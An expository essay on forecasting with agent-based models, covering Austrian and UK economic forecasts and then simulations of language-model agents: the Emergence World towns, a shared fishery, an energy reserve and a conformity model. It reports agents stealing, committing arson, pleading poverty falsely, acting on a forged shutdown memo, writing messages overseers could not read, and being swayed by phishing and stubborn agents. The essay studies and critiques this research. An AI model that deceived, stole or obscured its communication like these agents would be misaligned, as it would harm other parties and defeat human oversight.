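Path dependence, in which earlier events restrict what can happen later, makes small accidents important. If most of the pharmacies signed with one wholesaler because its salesman called first, a forecaster has to know that. But path dependence also rules out some outcomes, and a forecaster may be able to identify those even without knowing which of the others will occur. How useful this is depends on which outcomes are excluded; a well-founded forecast that the warehouse will not run out before March, for example, would be very useful.

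Forecasting is hardest when a system keeps creating new kinds of agents, actions and rules. Researchers call such systems "wicked", a term urban planners used in the 1970s for problems with no agreed formulation. More computing power doesn't help, because the data are missing. Pharmacy records from 2015 contain no orders placed by language-model agents, so a model could reproduce all of those records and still be no use for predicting what such agents will do. The problem is severe for AI populations because companies replace the underlying language models so often. A model of the present system can still serve as an alarm, since something has probably changed when real orders begin to differ from the simulated ones.

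Finally, people and agents react to forecasts. If the wholesaler believes a forecast of a shortage and rations the drug, the shortage may never come, although the model was right about what would otherwise have happened. If the pharmacies' agents read the same forecast, they may order extra and cause the shortage. A conditional prediction can partly avoid this problem by specifying the response, as in "if nobody rations the drug", but a forecast has to predict the response, including who will believe the forecast.

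### The Austrian economy, quarter by quarter

Economists have gone furthest in testing agent-based models against numerical data. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) describes a recent shift, within a few years, from models that reproduced general patterns to models that forecast time series, in some cases as well as or better than standard models.

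In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated Austria at full scale, with about 8.9 million people. They took the number of firms in each of 62 industries from business statistics, the purchases each industry makes from the others from national accounts, and tax rates from government figures. The agents follow rules of thumb and predict growth and inflation by fitting a simple statistical rule to past data.

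The researchers set the model to the state of the economy in each of 39 quarters, from early 2010 to late 2019. From each starting point they ran it forward for up to three years and averaged 500 runs. They did the same exercise with four standard methods:

- An AR(1) model forecasts a quantity such as growth from its own value in the previous quarter.
- A VAR(1) model uses the previous quarter's values of several quantities at once.
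- A VECM adds long-run relationships between those quantities.
- A DSGE model, the kind that central banks use, assumes that households and firms plan ahead rationally.

The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of GDP forecasts, roughly in per cent, calculated from the figures that Poledna and colleagues report.

| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
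|---|---|---|---|
| VAR(1) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| VECM | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| AR(1) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| DSGE | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Agent-based | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Three years ahead, the agent-based model and the AR(1), the simplest method, both had about half the error of the VAR(1). The VECM had the smallest errors at every horizon. *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), an earlier version of the work, claimed in its abstract that the model's forecasts "significantly outperform" those of the standard models in the long run. The results support only the weaker claim in the 2023 abstract, that the model can compete with the standard ones.

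The agent-based model's GDP forecasts showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from those of the VAR(1) or the AR(1). But the test covered 39 quarters, which contain only three separate three-year periods, so it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

Accuracy varied more in the forecasts for individual industries. One quarter ahead, the agent-based model's error for construction was 24% below that of a VAR(1). Three years ahead, its error for real estate was 3.7 times that of the VAR(1). Poledna and colleagues had expected real estate to be hard to forecast, because its official figures partly reflect how statisticians estimate rents.

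None of this is prediction by the strict definition, because the researchers already knew what had happened in the 2010s. They also used revised data that no forecaster had at the time, and Austria's tables of purchases between industries appear four or five years late. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge this and say they mainly wanted to see how well the model fits the Austrian economy. But they took most of the parameters directly from the accounts, which left them little room to adjust the model until its forecasts looked good.

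In another version, the models received the actual values of exports, imports and government consumption. The agent-based model's error for GDP three years ahead fell from about 3.0 to about 1.3. Part of this gain is automatic, since all three are components of GDP. Still, it gives some idea of how much less accurate a forecast can be than a conditional prediction from the same model.

The Austrian team made one real forecast. In April 2020 they projected that, with a lockdown until mid-May, Austria's economy would shrink by slightly more than 6% that year. It shrank by 6.6%. The match was partly luck, because Austria locked down again in November, which the scenario did not include. Their projection for 2021 is weaker evidence, because they could compare it only with other institutes' forecasts.

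### The fall in UK output in 2020

A second team published its forecast for the United Kingdom on 21 May 2020. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) assess its accuracy in *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model*. Their model has 55 industries. Each simulated day, industries hire or lay off workers, order supplies, and produce as much as their workers and stocks allow. An industry that can't meet demand divides its output among its customers in proportion to their orders. Each industry then updates its stocks.

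The difficult question was when a missing input stops production. Standard models often assume either that every input is essential or that firms can freely substitute one for another. The team had industry analysts rate which inputs were essential to each industry, and the model let production continue as long as those were available.

They forecast that output in the second quarter of 2020 would be 21.5% below its level in the last quarter of 2019. Early estimates from the Office for National Statistics put the fall at 22.1%. The Bank of England had forecast a fall of roughly 30%, and the median forecast from other institutions and financial firms, put on the same basis, was about 18%.

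This was a real forecast and a good one. It was easier than its date suggests, because 51 of the quarter's 91 days had already passed, although official figures for them had not yet appeared. The forecast also assumed a plan for reopening the economy that was very close to the one the government chose. It is only one success, and a forecaster who guessed at random between 15% and 30% would have landed within one percentage point of the official figure about one time in eight.

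The industry figures provide more evidence because there are many of them. The original forecast had an average error of 13.5% across industries and did badly on vehicle manufacturing and air transport. The team later revised the model and reduced the average error to 11.8%, but they already knew the actual figures when they revised it.

We should also ask how much the model contributed beyond the shocks that the researchers put into it. The crash in Artificial Anasazi came mostly from the climate record, and the slump in a lockdown model could come mostly from assumptions about which industries must close. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) compares the effect of the choice of shocks with the effect of how the model represents production. The later paper by Pichler and colleagues finds that the direct shocks alone would understate the damage, and that a realistic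 account of essential inputs strongly affects accuracy, so the modelled links between industries did contribute to the forecast.

It is less clear that the best real-time result in this record can be credited to agent-based modelling, because the model has only one representative firm for each industry and one representative household for the whole country. Pichler and colleagues note that it does not consider individual households and firms, but they place it in the agent-based tradition because it runs forward from simple rules instead of solving for an equilibrium. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* lists it among the successes of economic agent-based models. Under the ordinary definition, which involves many individual agents, it is a borderline case.

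### What the economists had to work with

Both teams could draw on decades of work by national statistical offices, which showed how many people each industry employed, what it bought and from whom, and how much of its output it exported. In the Austrian model, every euro that one agent spends must also be another agent's income, which rules out many mistakes. Comparable data for the forty pharmacies would include daily stock levels, delivery times, and a count of which pharmacies use which purchasing agent. A wholesaler might be able to collect these data. Most simulated societies of AI agents don't represent a particular place or market, so no such data exist for them.

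Poledna's team could also test its economic model against the past, starting it in 39 different quarters and measuring its error each time. People who simulate collapse among AI agents usually have no comparable record of real populations that includes both collapses and survivals. Without one, they can't tell whether the simulator predicts collapse too often or too rarely.

Forecasts of rare failures are harder to test. Suppose the warehouse runs out in one month out of fifty. A forecaster who always says "no shortage next month" is right 98% of the time but never warns of a shortage. A useful forecaster would have to give a probability each month, and those probabilities would have to be more accurate than a constant 2%. With about one shortage every four years, checking this would take a long time. Testing forecasts for many wholesalers at once would be quicker, provided their shortages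 were reasonably independent.

GDP is easier to forecast because a new figure comes out every quarter and usually differs little from the last. The Austrian tests covered a decade with a slowdown but no collapse, so they provide little evidence about whether such a model can predict an abrupt change. The two lockdown forecasts did concern a collapse, but both teams started from a shock that had already happened and estimated how far its effects would spread.

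The same kind of forecast may be possible for AI agents. Once the lorry has broken down and the first large orders have arrived, a wholesaler with live stock data could try to forecast how many pharmacies will be without the drug by Friday. It could compare this forecast with one from a simple rule, such as assuming that tomorrow's orders will match today's, and by Saturday it would know which was more accurate.

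## Simulated societies run by language models

Readers can't check most simulated societies of AI agents against real data, so they have to judge them by their design, the number of runs, and whether the runs support the claims. The best-known example is Emergence World, a simulated town owned by Emergence AI, a New York start-up that develops AI agents. Simulations in which agents share a fishery or an electricity reserve are less publicized but mostly better experiments.

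### Five towns for fifteen days

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of the town for 15 days each. Every copy had ten agents with the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and only the language model differed. Four towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The researchers chose these cheaper models over the companies' best ones because running ten agents for 15 days takes a lot of computing.

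The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Agents have over 120 tools for moving around, talking, publishing blog posts, running code and searching the internet. They keep memories and diaries from one day to the next, and they receive New York's real weather and news.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, the town's currency, and each agent starts with three. An agent can earn more by pitching its recent achievements at a regular meeting, where the agents vote on who deserves a grant. Other agents can also give it credits, or it can steal them.

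Agents govern the town by voting. A proposal needs 70% support, so in a town of ten the proposer has to win six other votes. A separate language model administers the town hall and carries out approved proposals, which may amend the constitution, create an agent or delete one.

The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the agents have a tool for each. They can punch another agent, take up to ten credits from someone nearby, or set fire to a building, which closes it for four hours. Akkil and colleagues included these tools to see whether agents would use them and how the others would respond.

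The table combines their survival figures with crime counts from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's web account of the study. The proposal figures for the Grok and mixed towns come from a news report, IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
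| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 proposals, 37% rejected |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about four days) | 183 | 10 proposals, 80% approved |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within seven days) | 2 | No votes cast |

Some of these numbers are unreliable. Akkil and colleagues count 237 violations in the mixed town, not 352. They also attribute 28 arsons to one of its agents, Flora, in a table but 56 in the text.

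The two extinctions had little in common. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, and the victim hit back at once. The first theft followed 73 minutes later, and by the end of the day five agents had broken the rules. The GPT-5-mini agents almost never broke the rules, but they did too little to keep their energy up.

The GPT-5-mini extinction may not be a collective failure, because an agent that neglects its own energy would probably die even if it lived alone. The Grok collapse is more likely to be one, since punching and stealing need a victim. But every town in the study started with ten agents, so we don't know how a lone Grok agent would have fared.

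The Claude town was orderly, and its agents added 32 articles to the constitution. They also approved nearly everything, which the researchers class as rubber-stamping, and they lied about money more often than the agents of any other town. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against the record of credits and confirmed 18 in which a Claude agent pleaded poverty while it still had credits. (A plea sent to five neighbours counts five times, so there were far fewer than 18 separate episodes.)

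Akkil and colleagues draw their most ambitious conclusion from the mixed town. They argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, which they call normative drift. The two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, after committing none in their own town. One of them, Kade, committed all three against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. This shows that a Claude agent can retaliate when provoked, but it is weak evidence of normative drift.

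The Grok agents changed more, with violations making up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. However, the higher figure covers only the few days before the Grok town died out. Crime in the mixed town also levelled off in the second week, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the population may have developed some internal restraint. Emergence AI's web account mentions a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died.

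### How far one run goes

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and report one representative run for each town. They say each town's general behaviour was the same across runs, while the exact numbers varied. They do not give the number of runs or the spread of the results. In their limitations section, they make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations rather than causal claims about the models.

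Without the number of runs, readers can't tell how precisely the results pin down the Grok town's extinction rate. Suppose every run ended in extinction. With three runs, the true rate could still be as low as 37%, because at that rate three extinctions in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). With ten runs, the rate would be 74% or more by the same standard.

Elsewhere the researchers are less cautious. When they define their measure of crime, they attribute a high count under identical rules to the model rather than to the environment. That doesn't follow, because a different environment might have changed the ranking, and this one encourages conflict. Each agent has a need for influence, which it can satisfy by winning votes, writing blog posts, or asserting dominance physically. The prompt lists punching as an example of physical dominance, then adds that violence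 is criminal. The conflict mediator's role is to manufacture conflict, and the intelligence specialist's role is to take what it can. Agents are advised to use the arson tool "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

An agent that burns down the library after reading this prompt may be acting out the role it was given. The Claude agents read the same text and burned nothing, so the wording doesn't make violence inevitable. The violence depends on both the model and the prompt, and a study with one set of prompts can't separate their effects.

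None of the five towns was populated by agents following a fixed rule, the comparison that Janssen's work on Artificial Anasazi recommends. Running the town with simple programs that recharged whenever their energy ran low and pitched at every meeting would show how hard it is to survive there. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the Claude agents' survival was an achievement or whether any sensible program would have survived too.

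Two of the broader claims also need more evidence than these runs provide. Emergence AI writes that agent societies reach tipping points, where coordination either emerges fully or collapses. But this study could not locate a tipping point, because it only swapped one model for another and did not vary any quantity. Akkil and colleagues suggest that early data might predict how a town will end, because the towns had clearly diverged within a week, but two of the five had already died out by then.

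The simulations are still a possibility proof. They show that, with these prompts and rules, ten agents running Grok 4.1 Fast can die out in about four days, and ten running Claude Sonnet 4.6 can last the full 15 days without a recorded crime.

### The second series

Emergence AI released the results of a second series on 15 September 2026. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) reported cautiously for Bloomberg that the results "purport to show" how agents cope with unexpected events. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) reports that the runs began on 29 June in eight towns with identical starting conditions. Seven towns each used a single model (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5), and the eighth used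 a mix of models.

The Grok town died out on day four again. Inc. Russia reports that most of the other towns ran for 16 days and the mixed town ran for 21.

The four model families that appear in both series allow a crude test of how well the first predicts the second. Someone who expected the results to repeat would have forecast that the Grok and GPT towns would die out and the Claude and Gemini towns would last, and would have been right about three of the four. Assuming that every town would last, which requires no knowledge of Emergence World, would also have been right about three. However, only the forecast based on the first series would have identified the town that failed and the day it failed.

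The platform's energy rules may partly explain the matching day, which makes the match less impressive. In the second series, the platform removed an agent after 24 hours at zero energy, and Inc. Russia reports that all ten Grok agents were removed this way. If the agents in both Grok towns stopped earning enough to recharge, the rate at which the platform drains energy would largely determine the date. The drain rate can't be the whole explanation, because the passive GPT-5-mini agents had lasted up to a week.

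Other patterns recurred only in part. Agents that had committed dozens or hundreds of harmful acts a day when living only with agents of the same model again behaved far better in a mixed town. But Gemini agents had committed more than 90% of the violations in the first mixed town, whereas Grok agents turned to violent or unlawful acts most often in the second. The extinction of the GPT agents did not recur. That may be because GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than GPT-5-mini, but the set-up had also changed.

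The biggest addition was three staged attacks. The researchers sent the agents phishing messages starting on day four, sent them a forged memo on day ten saying that human legislators planned to shut down their town, and gave them a search tool on day 13 that opened other agents' private diaries. The attacks don't explain the collapse of the Grok town, which happened before the phishing reached it.

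No town handled all three well. Agents in all seven surviving towns recognised the phishing and warned one another, but some of them kept interacting with the malicious material. No town's agents checked the forged memo before acting on it. The DeepSeek agents published a correction after two and three-quarter hours, while the Claude agents took two days. The Claude agents also kept pursuing a shared aim after the researchers had restricted it.

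La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that researchers could not understand up to about 55% of messages in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, compared with less than 5% most of the time in the Qwen and Mistral towns. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, concluded that seeing what agents write does not guarantee understanding it. This is a reasonable concern for anyone planning to supervise agents by reading their messages.

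The researchers ran each of the eight towns only once. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that the results show that such behaviour is possible under the given conditions, but not how often it would happen in repeated runs or in real systems.

### Realism and reception

Akkil and colleagues defend the realism of their town by comparing it with ordinary tests of AI agents, which they liken to exams. These tests give one agent a short, tidy task, whereas a company's agents may run for weeks, accumulate memories, and deal with other companies' agents they were never tested with. The town reproduces these conditions and adds news that the researchers did not write. The staged attacks arrived through the mailboxes and noticeboard that the agents used every day, just as deployed agents encounter hostile text in emails and on web pages.

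This is a good argument for long tests with mixed populations, but a less convincing defence of this particular town. A customer-service agent has no arson tool, doesn't die when its money runs out, and usually has an employer who can switch it off when customers complain. Using New York's weather makes the town more lifelike, but no more like a workplace. Live Science raised this doubt in the headline of *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, which continues with a question about whether the agents would do the same in the real world.

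The researchers' main practical advice is that developers stop relying on written prohibitions alone and build software that blocks harmful actions regardless of the model's output. This advice depends much less on how realistic the simulation is, because one agent that reads a prohibition and then violates it is enough to show that prohibitions can fail. Emergence AI goes further and argues that "formally verified safety architectures", systems mathematically proven to stay within set limits, must become a foundation of autonomous AI. The company's business is AI agents, so it is not neutral, although its account of the study does not advertise such a system as a product.

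Press coverage was often bolder than the paper. Fortune (2026) called the first results a cautionary tale for a time when companies are handing work to autonomous agents. IBTimes UK described a viral video claiming that Grok "killed everyone". *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, an article on the Romanian site Ziare.com, quotes researchers as warning that in the long run AI agents will break our rules, especially when they work with other AIs. This warning is close to a forecast, though it has no date or probability, and it doesn't follow from a study in which one of the five towns recorded no crimes. The paper's limitations section supports the claim that agents can break rules, but not that they will.

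### Sharing a fishery

Experiments with a shared resource leave out most of the town's detail, but their rules fit on a page and they can be run enough times to count the outcomes. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, groups of language-model agents harvest a renewable resource, such as a fishery, that collapses if they take too much. Most groups failed to preserve it.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, lets the agents in a similar fishery write their own laws. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to the capacity of the lake:

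next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch))

Each agent needs seven fish a round, so the group needs 35. An agent that falls short uses its savings, and it leaves the game permanently when they run out. After fishing, the agents talk and may propose laws, written as short computer programs, that can cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the game, then the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority stays in force.

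For every row and condition in the table, Rehm ran eight models five times each, for a total of 40 runs. "Nobody starved" means the group lasted 12 rounds without losing anyone to hunger, though it may have expelled somebody. "Anyone left" means at least one agent was still fishing at the end.

| Lake | Most the lake can replace each round | Nobody starved: no laws / laws | Anyone left: no laws / laws |
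|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 100 | 50 | 21 / 30 | 29 / 34 |
| Capacity falls to 65 | 32.5 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 9 |
| Capacity falls to 56 | 28 | 0 / 1 | 8 / 10 |

The most surprising failures are in the top row. If each agent caught seven fish a round from a full lake of 100, 65 would remain, the stock would double, up to the lake's limit of 100, and every agent could survive indefinitely. Without laws, the language-model agents missed this outcome in 19 of 40 runs. The lake's conditions can't explain these failures, because this one-line rule would have succeeded every time. Laws seemed to help, but the improvement is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons.

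In the bottom row, the same one-line rule fails. From a full lake of 56, a catch of 35 leaves 21 fish, which double to 42. Another catch of 35 leaves 7, which double to 14, and the next catch empties the lake. A collapse here is weaker evidence about the agents, because the lake can feed only four of them. To avoid starvation, the group has to expel a member or live partly on savings.

The agents often saw that a proposed law would expel someone and voted against it. Across the ordinary runs with laws, nearly 17% of proposals would have expelled someone named in the checker's preview, and only 1.6% of those passed. When Rehm replayed one such law in a controlled vote, approval was 8% if the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, but 55% if the removal lay in the future. A single sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

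Two changes helped on the poorest lake. When the agents could reason at greater length, 11 of 40 groups avoided starvation, all of them by reducing their membership. With a shared treasury of 100 units, 11 groups also avoided starvation, and ten of them kept all five members. The treasury could have covered the shortfall of seven fish a round for the whole game, but most groups that had it still failed.

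Rehm concludes that how people present a choice to these agents affects the agents' laws more than their ethical beliefs do. The replayed votes support this for eight models and the laws he tested, but we can't infer from them how often agents outside the simulator will vote on anything comparable.

### Sharing an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) gives the clearest account of when a shared resource fails. Four agents, all running the same model, each manage a site that has 7.25 kilowatt-hours of spare electricity by day and needs 10 at night. Each site is therefore 2.75 kilowatt-hours short, and the group is 11 short. The agents can store spare electricity in their own batteries, give some to a shared reserve, draw from the reserve at night, or cut their consumption.

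The reserve renews itself like a fish stock. With S for the energy in it, K for its capacity and r for its renewal rate, each day adds:

r × S × (1 − S/K)

Renewal peaks when the reserve is half full, at 30 out of a capacity of 60, which is also where the reserve starts. The researchers kept the agents' needs fixed and changed only r, so that total demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak renewal. When demand was 1.2 times peak renewal, the reserve could replace at most 9.17 of the 11 kilowatt-hours the group needed.

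The researchers told the agents to keep their own supply going for as long as the run lasted. The agents were also told that the reserve was finite and that heavy use could shrink it for everyone, but they weren't told to preserve it. They couldn't communicate, see what the others took or find out that a run lasted 24 rounds. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, running each model ten times in each of six conditions, for 180 runs in all.

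When demand was at or below peak renewal, the reserve stayed at or very near a sustainable level. When demand was 1.1 times peak renewal, the reserve shrank with all three models. At 1.2 times, it effectively ran out in 29 of 30 runs, on average after 14 rounds with Grok, 17 with Gemini and 20 with GPT. The reserve also ran out when the researchers gave it a fast renewal rate and raised demand to match.

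For a rough calculation, the language models can be replaced with a rule that stores all spare electricity and draws the missing 2.75 kilowatt-hours every night. Ignoring wear on the reserve, storage losses and any charge already in the batteries, the reserve holds steady when demand equals peak renewal and runs dry in the tenth round when demand is 20% higher. The threshold therefore comes from the renewal formula rather than the language models, which lasted longer than this rule.

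The agents failed even though, at the start, the group could have held the reserve steady by using only 1.83 kilowatt-hours less each night, or slightly under half a kilowatt-hour out of each agent's ten. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues confirmed with a separate optimisation that one policy would have sustained the reserve if all four agents had followed it. In their calculations, even selfish agents sustained the reserve if they valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's, but at 90% they drained it much as the language models did.

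The researchers say the populations behave like impatient optimisers, but they don't claim to know why. Planning poorly, misunderstanding how the reserve renews itself and failing to coordinate could each produce the same decline. More reasoning sharply reduced depletion in the Gemini groups but made no clear difference in the others.

In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' strongest result, the reserve ran effectively empty within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs, with these models, this prompt and demand 20% above peak renewal. This measured frequency supports a conditional prediction about further runs of the same simulator. Nobody could make such a prediction for Emergence World without knowing how many times each town ran. They also say the same problem can arise wherever agents share computing capacity or emergency reserves. That is a claim about possibility, and they acknowledge that their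 simplified reserve limits how directly their results apply to real systems. To apply the findings, a power company would first need to know how its own reserve recovers, how much its agents can cut back, and whether those agents can talk to one another.

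## Mathematical models that predict when an AI population will fail

The energy-reserve experiment found its threshold by counting failures at four levels of demand. With an equation that fits the agents' behaviour, researchers can also predict the outcome in conditions they haven't tried, and then test the prediction. Four papers from 2026 offer such equations for populations of AI agents. The papers differ greatly in how far anyone has tested their predictions.

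### Fifty agents and two opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave every agent in a population one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". All the agents in a run used the same language model. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and their opinions, and told it to choose which opinion to support. The researchers used nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. The populations usually had 50 agents.

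They describe the state of the group with a single number, the collective opinion m. If N_a of the N agents hold opinion a and N_b hold opinion b:

m = (N_a − N_b) / N

The value of m is 0 when the group is evenly split, 1 or −1 when it is unanimous, and −0.6 when 40 of 50 agents hold opinion b.

The researchers then measured how often an agent chose opinion a at each value of m. For almost every language model and pair of opinions, the results followed the same S-shaped curve:

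P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values a small majority decides its choice. h measures bias, and is positive if the agent leans towards opinion a. An agent with h = 0.2 is undecided when m = −0.2, which means that 60% of the others hold opinion b. With β = 2, this agent picks opinion a 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 8% of the time when nine-tenths of them hold opinion b.

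Physicists already knew this formula from the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others and with an outside magnetic field. A magnet can stay magnetised against a weak outside field. De Marzo and colleagues realised that a group of agents might similarly get stuck in a state that goes against its own bias.

### When a group can get stuck

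Suppose the population is large enough for chance to average out. When the collective opinion is m, new choices average 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. If that average is higher than m, the population drifts towards opinion a, and if it is lower, the population drifts towards b. The drift stops where

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

The condition for a lasting state opposed to the bias follows in four steps, taking h as positive:

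1. Plot the right-hand side as a curve and the left-hand side as a diagonal line. The curve is never steeper than β. If β is 1 or less, it crosses the line only once, and the population always ends up on the side its bias favours.
2. If β is above 1, the curve may cross the line three times. The population can settle at the highest crossing, which agrees with its bias, or at the lowest, which opposes it. The middle crossing is a watershed from which the population drifts away in either direction.
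3. A stronger bias brings the lowest crossing and the watershed closer together until they merge. At that point the curve only touches the line, so the two have the same slope, and β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]) = 1. Since tanh[β(m + h)] equals m there, β(1 − m²) = 1, and the size of m is √(1 − 1/β).
4. Putting this value back into the equation for m gives the largest bias that still allows a trapped state.

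A population can therefore stay trapped only if β is above 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

A population with β = 2 and h = 0.2 is below the limit. Its tipping point is at m = −0.43, or about 36 of 50 agents on opinion b. If it starts with 40 agents on b, it will usually settle with about 47 on b, even though every agent leans towards a. If it starts with 30 on b, it will usually move to a. A population with the same β and h = 0.3 is above the limit and drifts back to a from any starting point. Yet agents from the two populations are hard to tell apart individually. When shown an even split, agents in the first population pick a 69% of the time and agents in the second pick it 77% of the time.

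A trapped group can still escape if it is finite, because a run of unlikely choices can carry it back over the watershed. A rough calculation from the same formula suggests that the group with h = 0.2 would escape after a few hundred turns per agent if it had 50 members, but only after billions of turns per agent if it had 500.

In the simulations, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they always moved to self-identification. When 35 agents started on biological sex classification, some runs ended on each opinion, and when 45 did, nearly every run stayed there. Agents running the same model always returned from fossil fuels to renewable energy, and agents running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender pair. More than 60% of opinion pairs fell below the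 limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

### Why temporary pressure can last

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, and later removed them. For example, 50 ordinary agents with β = 2 and h = 0.2 might nearly all hold opinion a when 20 stubborn agents that support b join them. The ordinary agents now see more support for b, so a few of them switch. This increases the support that the rest see, so more of them switch, until almost everyone holds b. If the stubborn agents then leave, the group stays on b because each ordinary agent still sees a large majority for b among the others. The agents have no memory of the stubborn ones, which now affect them only through the current opinions.

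To calculate how many stubborn agents this takes, write z for the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent and s for their opinion, which is 1 or −1. Ordinary agents respond to everyone they see, so the equation becomes

m = tanh[β(m_tot + h)], where m_tot = (m + zs) / (1 + z)

The tipping point is the value of z at which the state that agrees with the bias disappears, again because the curve touches the line without crossing it. The table applies these formulas to a group of 50 ordinary agents.

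| | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bias that allows a trapped state | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Stubborn agents needed if h = 0.2 | 20, with a lasting effect | 28, with a lasting effect |
| Stubborn agents needed if h = 0.3 | 27, but the group recovers when they leave | 36, with a lasting effect |

In the paper's demonstration, 35 stubborn agents moved the Gemma group to "biological sex classification", and it stayed there after they left. On energy, the group recovered even after 225 stubborn agents had surrounded it. The paper says that fewer than 10% are sometimes enough. Under the formula, so few agents can tip a group against its bias only if the bias is weak and β is below about 1.5.

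### How well the predictions did

The researchers tested the calculated limit on 20 random opinion pairs for each of the nine language models, with ten runs per pair. Every run started with about 95% of the agents opposed to the bias. They report that the limit correctly separated the pairs that stayed trapped from those that recovered.

To test the predicted tipping points, they changed the stubborn agents in a group of 50 a few at a time, going from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back again. They recorded where the majority flipped in each direction and compared those points with the calculated values. Individual results scatter around the calculated values, but the averages follow them closely.

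Both tests used data that played no part in the fitting, since β and h came from single choices and the tests concerned what whole groups did. But the tests were not very demanding. These agents have no memory and see everyone, so the choice curve is the simulation's complete rule, and anyone who has measured it accurately can work out how the group will behave, apart from chance. The results confirm that the curve was accurate and that 50 agents are enough for a large-population formula to work. They can't show whether the formula would still work for agents that remember, argue or see only a few neighbours. The formula also can't predict anything about a new language model or topic until someone has measured β and h for it.

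De Marzo and colleagues make three claims that need different evidence. One is that aligned individuals don't guarantee an aligned group. Their simulations support this with a counterexample, showing that a group's position can't always be inferred from its members' bias. The simulations are less conclusive about safety tests, because the researchers measured bias by showing agents a list of other agents' opinions instead of testing each agent alone. "Misaligned" here also means only that a group settles against its own leaning, so a population that prefers cats but gets stuck on dogs would count.

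Another claim is a conditional prediction that a group with β and h inside the limits will stay trapped if it starts far enough on the wrong side. This is the claim the researchers tested, and it held up well in the simulation.

They also write that the problem is "likely to worsen as models become more capable". This is closer to a forecast, although it has no date. Their evidence is that larger models conform more than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families they compared, Qwen2.5. In the other two, the larger model also had a slightly stronger bias, which makes trapping less likely. Stronger conformity also has mixed effects in their equations. As the table shows, raising β from 2 to 3 lets more populations become trapped, but an attacker then needs more stubborn agents to trap them.

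### What the researchers held fixed

The agents could not recall earlier rounds or even their own previous opinion. Each agent could see every other agent's opinion, but nobody gave reasons. Each had to choose one of two short labels, and the program discarded any other answer. If a language model could reason at length before answering, the researchers turned this off or set it to the minimum. An agent that could think, decline to answer or ask why the others disagreed might conform less, or it might find better arguments for conforming.

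Another difficulty is that the prompt does not name the two options separately, so an agent learns what they are from the list of other agents' opinions. Once the rest of the group is unanimous, the alternative no longer appears in the prompt. This may make unanimous groups more stable than they would be if every agent saw both options each time.

De Marzo and colleagues made three checks, each on three opinion pairs:

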